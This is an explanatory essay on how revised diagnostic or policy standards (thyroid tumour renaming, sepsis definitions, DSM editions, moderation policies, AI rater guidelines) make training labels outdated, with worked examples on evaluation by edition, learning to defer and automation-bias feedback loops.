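Developers usually split one archive at random into training and test sets. If the archive's labels follow the old edition, the labels in both sets do too. In the 1,000-case example, the developer would see an accuracy of 93.5% and have no reason to suspect a problem.

A good update would also fail on the same test set if, after retraining on new labels, the model flagged only 3 of the 60 affected cases instead of 54 and its other answers stayed the same.

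| | Accuracy on old labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated model | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| Updated model | 88.4% | 93.8% |

The updated model appears to lose five points when it is scored on the old labels. If half of the affected cases had old labels and half had new ones, both models would score the same, about 91.1%. A competition that ranks entries on old labels can therefore reward models for following an edition that hospitals no longer use.

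Testing at a second hospital helps only if that hospital's labels follow the new edition. Even then, the developer may mistake a fall from 93.5% to 88.7% for the effect of a different scanner or different patients. Accuracy on the unaffected cases can help to distinguish these causes from the new definition. In the example, the model is right on 881 of the 940 unaffected cases (93.7%) under either edition. The new definition cannot lower that figure, but an unfamiliar scanner probably would.

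### Evaluation by edition

Before the classification is revised, the developer should freeze the test set by fixing the list of cases, saving the model's raw output for each one, and storing the labels in a column that names their edition. After a revision, experts add their new labels in a separate column and leave the old one unchanged. They should not see the model's answers while relabelling, because this may bias their labels towards those answers. The relabelled test cases must also stay out of the next training set, even if they would be useful there.

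The developer can then report the results under each edition. The Bethesda system, which sorts thyroid needle samples into six categories by their risk of cancer, already reports risk this way. Sahli and colleagues reproduce its table, which gives two risks for each category. For "suspicious for malignancy", the risk is 50% to 75% if NIFTP counts as malignant and 45% to 60% if it counts as benign.

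Such published ranges can't replace relabelling. Sahli and colleagues cite two groups of patients in which the same category's cancer rate fell, by 41.5 percentage points in one and 23.4 in the other, so a developer who used either correction at another hospital could be far off.

Affected cases need their own line in the results:

| Cases | Accuracy, old edition | Accuracy, new edition |
|---|---|---|
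| All 1,000 | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| 940 unaffected | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 60 affected | 90% | 10% |

The last line shows which edition of the classification the model follows, but this is hard to see from the overall accuracy. Any cases that a revision adds to the cancer category need a separate line in the results.

Some cases will have no label under the new edition because nobody kept the necessary tissue or test result. Suppose 20 of the 60 cases have no new label, and the model had flagged 18 of them. If all 20 are still cancer, accuracy under the new edition is 90.3%, and if none are, it is 88.7%. The positive predictive value is between 70.8% and 76.7%. Reporting these ranges is more honest than dropping the 20 cases.

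When several pathologists have read each case, the developer should report the model's agreement with each of them as well as with the panel. This can reveal a pathologist who still uses the old edition of the classification. If the model agrees with one pathologist on 54 of the 60 affected cases and with the others on about 6, that pathologist and the model are probably applying the same outdated rule.

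Disagreement between pathologists limits how well any model can score, and the reference standard can also favor the pathologists who helped set it. Suppose three pathologists are each right 85% of the time and err independently, and their majority vote is the reference standard. Each of them agrees with the majority on 87.3% of cases, partly because their own vote counts towards it. A model that is also right 85% of the time, and errs independently of them, agrees with the majority on only 80.7%, so it looks worse than the pathologists although it is equally accurate. A fair comparison scores each pathologist against a panel of the others, and the model against the same panels.

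Patient outcomes are worth adding to the evaluation wherever they exist. If 20 of the 1,000 patients later develop metastases and the model had flagged 18 of them, it flagged 90% of the dangerous cancers under either edition. The developer should count outcomes over the whole test set, not within each diagnosis, to avoid the Will Rogers phenomenon. Treatment affects these results, as it does outcome labels used for training.

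### What reporting guidelines ask for

Many journals ask authors to complete a reporting guideline, which is a checklist of what a paper should contain. Authors who follow STARD, the main checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, define its categories or cut-offs, and state whether the people who applied it knew the test results. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI.

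CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, also covers where the labels came from, how qualified the readers were and how much they disagreed. TRIPOD+AI (2024), for prediction models, covers how and when researchers assessed the outcome. STARD, CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI have no separate item for the edition of the classification. STARD's wording arguably requires authors to name the edition, since nobody can repeat a diagnosis without knowing the criteria. But an author who wrote only "confirmed by a pathologist after surgery" might well think that was enough.

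The thyroid literature suggests that a general requirement doesn't work well. In Silaghi and colleagues' table, 23 of the 40 studies have no NIFTP count. Seven of those date from 2018 or later, when the category was already well known. Nobody can rescore such a study under the new definition without going back to the hospital's records. Only nine of the 40 made it clear whether the pathologists knew the gene test's result when they made the diagnosis. That matters more for a borderline tumour than for an obvious one, because a "suspicious" result could change the diagnosis.

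Naming the edition doesn't always establish which criteria were applied. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Cell-Block-Based Targeted BRAF and RAS Testing* names the WHO's 2022 classification as its standard but lists the absence of true papillae among its criteria for NIFTP. The 2022 classification allows papillae in up to 1% of the tumour, and the stricter rule comes from the panel's 2018 revision. The wording may be loose, or the pathologists may have applied the older rule.

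To cover all this, a checklist item would need four entries: the edition, the exact criteria for any category that has recently changed, the group in which the study counts that category, and the number of test cases whose label differs from the previous edition. In the 1,000-case example, the last entry would be 60, and a reader who also knew that the model had flagged 54 of those cases could calculate both sets of scores.

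## Decide when to defer to experts in other fields

A pathologist's report that a tumour has invaded its capsule can be wrong, because the report doesn't affect whether the tumour crossed the capsule. But when a country's highest court rules that a contract is void, the ruling itself makes it void, and no later test can show that the contract was still in force. Developers train models on both kinds of expert answer and need to treat them differently when the standard changes.

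### Final, but not infallible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared the court's position to that of a scorer in a game in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Players without a scorer apply the scoring rule themselves and usually agree. Once they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score for the purposes of the game is whatever the scorer says. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even if nobody can reverse it. A game with no rule beyond the scorer's own choice would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

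This affects what counts as a labelling error. If a model is trained to forecast a final court's rulings, the court's mistakes belong in the training data, because the court may repeat them. If the model is meant to apply the law instead, those mistaken rulings are errors that the developer should fix. Hart was criticising theorists who thought that law is only a prediction of what courts will do. People also use rules to justify and criticise decisions, and a good forecast of a decision doesn't justify it.

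Most fields combine the authority to report findings with the authority to define categories. In oncology, a pathologist reports what is on the slide, and a committee decides which findings count as carcinoma. In another field, a developer can ask whether the expert's answer reports a finding or sets a definition, how often the definition changes, and whether later events could show that the expert was wrong.

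| Field | What the expert does | Revisions | Can later events check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | Reports findings that a committee's criteria turn into a diagnosis | Every few years | Partly, but often after a decade, and treatment obscures the result |
| Sepsis | Reports signs of infection and organ failure | 1991, 2001, 2016 | Partly, within days |
| Psychiatry | Interprets symptoms using a manual's criteria | 1980, 1994, 2013, 2022 | Weakly |
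| Content moderation | Rules on whether a post may stay up | Whenever the company chooses | Hardly at all, though an appeal can find that a moderator misapplied the policy |
| Rating AI assistants | Applies a company's guidelines, or states a preference | Several since 2024 | For factual accuracy, but seldom for tone or values |

### Sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second consensus definition, agreed in 2001, required an infection and some signs of illness from a long list. In practice, researchers usually required two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white cell count. The third definition, which Singer and colleagues published in 2016, requires organ dysfunction instead of those signs. Doctors measure it as a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems. Butler and colleagues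 use this revision as an example of a definition shift, because it changed which patients receive the label.

A young woman with flu, a temperature of 39°C and a pulse of 110 had sepsis by the older practice, but doesn't have it under the 2016 definition if her organs are working normally. An elderly man with pneumonia and failing kidneys may have no fever, and his heart medicine may keep his pulse low, so he could fail the four-sign test and still meet the new definition. In a study of more than 100,000 intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection and organ failure, about one in eight showed fewer than two of the four signs (Kaukonen et al., 2015). The revision therefore removed some patients from the category and added others, as the 2021 edition did for glioblastoma.

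Doctors could test the proposed criteria against deaths in hospital. Among intensive care patients with a suspected infection, Seymour and colleagues (2016) found that SOFA predicted death with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the four signs. The thyroid panel also used follow-up, but its noninvasive group had no deaths from the disease to analyse. Data on deaths can't determine where to set the threshold, because risk rises gradually with the score. Organ failure is also dangerous whatever causes it, so a score can predict death well without identifying infection well.

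Old sepsis cases are easier to relabel than old tumours. If the hospital stored temperatures, pulse rates and blood results, a computer can apply both definitions to the same patient. Two inputs still depend on people. The first is the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness used in one of SOFA's six parts, which Butler and colleagues note can vary with the rater. The second is the suspicion of infection, which Seymour and colleagues inferred from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If a warning program prompts a doctor to place those orders, the program helps create the label that developers later use to score it.

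Two definitions can also be in use at once. After 2016, the US Medicare programme kept the older kind of criteria in its measure of hospital quality, so the same patient could be counted as having sepsis in the quality report but not in a research study.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

American psychiatrists use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) to diagnose patients. Under the 1994 edition, they could not diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death unless the symptoms were especially severe. The 2013 edition, DSM-5, dropped that exception. A widow whose symptoms five weeks after her husband's death counted as normal grief under the 1994 edition could be diagnosed with major depression under DSM-5.

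The 2022 text revision then added prolonged grief disorder, which clinicians can diagnose in an adult only if the death was at least a year ago. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, requires six months. At eight months, the widow could therefore qualify under ICD-11 but not under the text revision. Her case is much like that of the leukaemia patients whom two 2022 classifications place in different categories.

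Psychiatrists have fewer ways to check their diagnoses than pathologists do. No blood test or scan establishes that someone has major depression. A pathologist can reread the same slide, but a patient's account may differ at the next interview. In the field trials for DSM-5, which Regier and colleagues reported in 2013, two clinicians interviewed the same patients separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. Later outcomes such as suicide or recovery don't establish whether the diagnosis was correct either. A patient who recovers on antidepressants might have had depression, an anxiety disorder or a difficult period without any disorder.

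Psychiatry also shows why expert agreement is not enough. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973, after years of pressure from gay activists and some of its own members. The next year, 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. A developer working in 1970 could have assembled a large and nearly unanimous panel, and a model trained on its opinions would have learned to label healthy people as ill. A panel drawn only from experts would have left out the people being diagnosed, who had a better case than most of the experts.

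The comparison with tumours also fails because people can change in response to how others classify them, so that the classification has to change as well. The philosopher Ian Hacking called these "looping effects". A diagnosis of autism, for example, may give someone a community and a new way of describing past experiences, which a clinician then hears at the next interview. Renaming a thyroid tumour doesn't change the tumour, though it may change what the patient chooses to do.

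### Content moderation

Social media companies train software on their moderators' decisions about whether posts break the rules. Lamaakal lists moderation among the fields where the correct answer can change because someone rewrote the rule. In January 2025, for example, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and began to allow some allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Moderators could have been right to remove such a post in December 2024 and right to leave an identical one up in February 2025.

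If researchers found that posts of this kind lead to harassment, that would be a reason to change the policy, but it wouldn't show that the February moderator had misread it. The revision was therefore a decision in the sense used for NIFTP, and involved little or no correction. A developer should store the policy version with each label and never "clean" the December removals as if they were mistakes.

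Moderators can still be wrong, as Hart's scorer can. They may overlook sarcasm or apply last year's policy out of habit. Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, can overturn the company's decision on a particular post, and Meta has committed to carrying out those rulings. But the board applies published standards and must give reasons, so its position is closer to an official scorer's than to "scorer's discretion".

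Oncologists' advice on provenance and affected cases transfers well to content moderation, but their advice on outcomes does not. Hospitals around the world use the WHO's classification, whereas each platform writes its own policy, so a model that applies one company's rules perfectly may be wrong on another company's site.

### People who rate AI assistants

Companies that build AI assistants use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare or score the assistant's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' guidelines therefore play the same role as an edition of a cancer classification. When OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidance for these raters.

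On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganized the Spec around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend. The other four are keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people to choose and act for themselves, and taking care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and an essentially unchanged order of authority among instructions. But a revision can leave most of a document alone and still create affected cases:

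- The new edition drops the sections "love humanity" and "be curious". A rater who had preferred an answer for its curiosity would no longer have that reason.
- Controlling side effects used to be a "root" principle, which users can't override. It is now a user-level principle, which they can. An assistant that refused a user's explicit instruction to ignore some side effect might therefore be right under one edition and wrong under the next. Mowshowitz relays another AI model's view that the practical difference is small, because of what users could already do.
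- The old list of risks separated misaligned goals from execution errors. The new one merges them into failures that originate with the model, and gives manipulation by third parties a category of its own. Old incident reports would convert easily to the merged category, but finding the cases of manipulation might require rereading them. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) had described harmful instructions as coming from users and developers.

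OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) presents compliance scores that rise from older models to newer ones. It attributes most of the rise to real improvement and a small part to measuring older models against more recent policies. Scoring each model under both its own edition and the current one, as with the 1,000 cancer cases, would show the size of that part. The post also explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. In October, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

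The Spec and a tumour classification rest on different kinds of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers and users give directions within them. Staff from many departments approve each update, and the company collects public feedback, but it has no counterpart to the pathology societies that nominate members of the WHO's editorial board. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make. If that is right, much of the Spec is a decision, and a rater can disagree with it without being wrong about a fact. A rater judging whether an answer gets a date or a dosage right can be wrong about a fact, and is in the same position as a pathologist.

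### Raters whose criteria move

People can also change how they judge while the written guidelines stay the same. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine experienced developers grade the output of language models. The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but had to grade answers to find out what their criteria were. Some wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and some reinterpreted old ones. Two of them at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and doubted that more time would fix it, because the criteria depended on the answers being graded.

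It is hard to tell whether such a change is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that participants are reacting to the particular outputs they saw rather than developing better standards. The two developers may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Grading a fixed set of answers again at the end, including some from a different model, would help show which explanation is right.

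Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a fixed comparison of this kind. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and the participants didn't know it would return. Their ratings were only moderately reliable, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Between the rounds, the team tuned an automatic evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The new ideas appeared better, but the gain disappeared once the team adjusted for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea.

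The word "drifts" in the title is a little strong. The repeated idea's score rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance, and the weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. Much of the variation may be inconsistency in no particular direction, as with the skin pathologists who disagreed with their own first reading a third of the time. Either way, one round of ratings is weak evidence that tuning has improved a model.

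Inconsistent raters can also change the final label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers found that the inconsistency leaned one way, whereas removing random noise should have moved verdicts about equally in both directions. They suggest that some raters have no settled view and answer because the task requires it. Removing inconsistent raters is still risky, because they may also differ from the rest in their values.

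Consistency also doesn't guarantee that raters mean the same thing. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat ratings can't detect this, just as they can't detect a pathologist's fixed habit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers another source of error, working conditions that shift the same rater's judgements between sessions. A record of the guidelines' edition should therefore also include the time and order of each rating.

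Pathologists can at least re-examine the tissue, and sometimes check the patient's later history, but a rater who changes their mind about which of two answers is more considerate may have nothing further to examine.

### Learning to defer

A developer can have the model answer some cases and hand the rest to an expert. In learning to defer, a system learns both how to answer and which cases to hand over. The basic rule is to hand over a case when the expert's answer has a lower expected loss than the model's best answer.

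Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 10, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and the model assigns a 20% chance of cancer. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for answering "not cancer" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for answering "cancer". A pathologist who is right on 90% of cancers and 90% of other cases has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The system should hand the case over unless using the pathologist's time adds a loss of more than 0.52, the difference between 0.8 and 0.28.

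If all errors count equally and the person's time is free, the rule becomes simpler. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give it as

defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all categories k

Here x is the input, m is the expert's answer and y is the label that counts as correct. The left side is the chance that the expert matches the label, and the right side is the chance that the model's best guess does. The expert can be more accurate than even an ideal model, because the expert may know things that x doesn't include.

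What the model learns depends on y. Suppose 100 thyroid tumours look alike in the image the model receives, and the only question is whether each one is a carcinoma. Under the pre-2016 criteria, 80 are carcinomas and 20 are not. Under the current criteria, 70 of those 80 are NIFTPs, so only 10 still count as carcinomas and 90 do not. Two pathologists examine each whole tumour, including its edge, and make no mistakes, but one uses the old criteria and the other uses the current ones.

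| | Match with old labels | Match with current labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model's best single answer | 80% ("carcinoma") | 90% ("not carcinoma") |
| Pathologist using the old criteria | 100% | 30% |
| Pathologist using the current criteria | 30% | 100% |
| Who should decide, according to the rule | The first pathologist | The second pathologist |

With old labels, the system learns to consult the out-of-date pathologist. If only the up-to-date pathologist is available, it learns never to consult them, because 30% is less than 80%. The rule works as intended in both columns, favouring whoever agrees with the standard that defines the loss.

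Training has the same effect. The loss function that Mou and colleagues describe has one term that raises the model's output for the labelled category and a second that raises its output for "defer", but only on cases where the expert's answer matches the label. The up-to-date pathologist's answers would never match the labels on the 70 renamed tumours, so the second term would not apply to those cases.

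Newer systems allow for changes in an expert's performance but assume that the correct labels stay fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and hands over fewer cases when performance drops. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts, it did better than a standard system that ignores time. But it explicitly assumes that the correct label for a given input doesn't change. If a pathologist adopted a new edition of the classification and the system still checked answers against old labels, the pathologist's performance would appear to drop, and the system would hand over fewer cases just when the pathologist could provide updated labels.

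*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets both the accuracy and the availability of experts vary as the system runs. Its simulation also switches some labels at random to a wrong category. A revised classification is harder to cope with because it switches a whole group of labels in the same direction, so extra data doesn't average the errors away.

Until someone has relabelled the cases affected by the revision, the system can send every case that resembles them to a person who uses the current edition of the classification, regardless of the estimated losses. Developers should also calculate each expert's accuracy separately for affected and unaffected cases. An expert who does badly only on the affected ones is probably using a different edition.

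### When the model helps to write the next labels

Once a hospital installs a model, its doctors' answers are no longer independent of it, and those answers may become the next training set.

Two studies from 2025 measured how wrong AI advice affects clinicians' judgments. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but they also had an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that wrong advice overturned a correct initial estimate. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had trained in using AI. Those who saw chatbot advice with deliberate errors in some cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for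 those whose advice had no such errors.

In the third study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a model can influence even the labels that doctors produce without its help.

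AI can also affect which patients get a label. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers at screening, so a dataset built from their patients would contain more low-grade invasive cancers than one built from the group screened without AI. A model trained on that dataset could become even better at finding these cancers, whether or not they were dangerous.

A small calculation shows when the loop preserves an outdated category. Suppose a revision means that a certain lesion should no longer count as cancer. Unaided, pathologists now call it cancer 20% of the time. The model still says "cancer" every time, and on a share d of cases the pathologist simply accepts its answer. The share of new labels that say "cancer" is then

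d × 1 + (1 − d) × 0.2

If d is 0.3, the share is 0.44, so a model retrained on these labels with a cut-off of 0.5 will switch to "not cancer". If d is 0.4, the share is 0.52, so the retrained model still outputs "cancer", as will every model after it. Whenever d is above 0.375, the models keep following the old edition indefinitely, although four in five unaided readings would reject it. At d = 0.4, measured agreement between the pathologists and the model on these lesions rises from 20% to 52%, which a developer could mistake for evidence that the model is right.

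The 7% in the tumour cell study is far below 37.5%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Doctors probably rely on a model more when they are unsure, as they are likely to be in the months after a revision. Showing a probability instead of a verdict should help. If pathologists who accept an output of 0.9 call the lesion cancer nine times in ten, then with d at 0.4 the share called cancer falls to 48% after one round of retraining, 31% after two and 24% after three, approaching the 20% they call cancer unaided.

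Developers can also break the loop directly by asking the pathologist to record an answer before seeing the model's, having a random sample of cases read without the model, and adding a provenance field for what the model displayed. They have to keep collecting the unassisted sample for as long as the model is in use, because Budzyń and colleagues' result suggests that doctors' own readings may change over time.

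Shankar and colleagues observed a similar loop among developers. Two wanted to relax their rule on proper nouns after seeing what the model tended to produce. A new version of the model tuned to the relaxed rule would have met a standard that the old version's output had influenced.

### Reasons to defer anyway

Outdated labels are a poor reason for a developer to ignore living experts, because experts assigned those labels under a standard that many of them have since abandoned. A pathologist who wrote "carcinoma" in 2012 might well write "NIFTP" for the same tumor today. A developer who trains a model on the old report and then overrules that pathologist's current opinion is not deferring to expertise.

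Experts can revise their views before anyone collects new training data. The thyroid panel renamed a tumour soon after learning how patients with it had fared, while a model keeps the old category until someone retrains it. Experts can also recognise a case that no edition of the classification covers. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A doctor that February could notice that these pneumonias were unusual, but a model trained on the codes had no category for them.

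Experts also often know things that the label doesn't record. The comments in a pathology report may contain a doubt that was left out of the dataset, and one of the hospitals in the melanoma study had extra stains that the expert panel never saw. When such an expert contradicts the label, learning to defer counts the disagreement as the expert's error. Before training, a developer should therefore send a sample of these disagreements to someone who can see all the evidence. If the expert is right in most of them, the estimated accuracy on the left side of the rule is too low and the system will defer too rarely.

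Accountability is a more mixed argument for deferring to experts. A doctor signs the report, can explain it to the patient and may have to answer for it in court, and a moderator's decision can be appealed. But accountability also distorts judgement. Most of the pathologists in the survey on renaming Grade Group 1 worried that colleagues would upgrade borderline cancers to avoid lawsuits. Someone who answers for missed cancers but never for unnecessary surgery will lean towards diagnosing cancer, and a system that defers to them will too.

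How far to defer to experts depends on what evidence could prove them wrong. A sepsis team can check its doctors' judgements against what happened to patients within a week, and should defer less where those judgements proved wrong. Oncologists can make the same check more slowly, though treatment will obscure some of the outcomes. Moderators usually have only the policy to check against, so the model should follow the current version, and moderators should overrule the model when it misapplies that version. For psychiatry and the values in an AI assistant's guidelines, agreement among experts is weaker evidence, because the people a category affects may have good reasons to reject it. Developers in those fields need to give patients and users a way to challenge the standard itself as well as individual answers.
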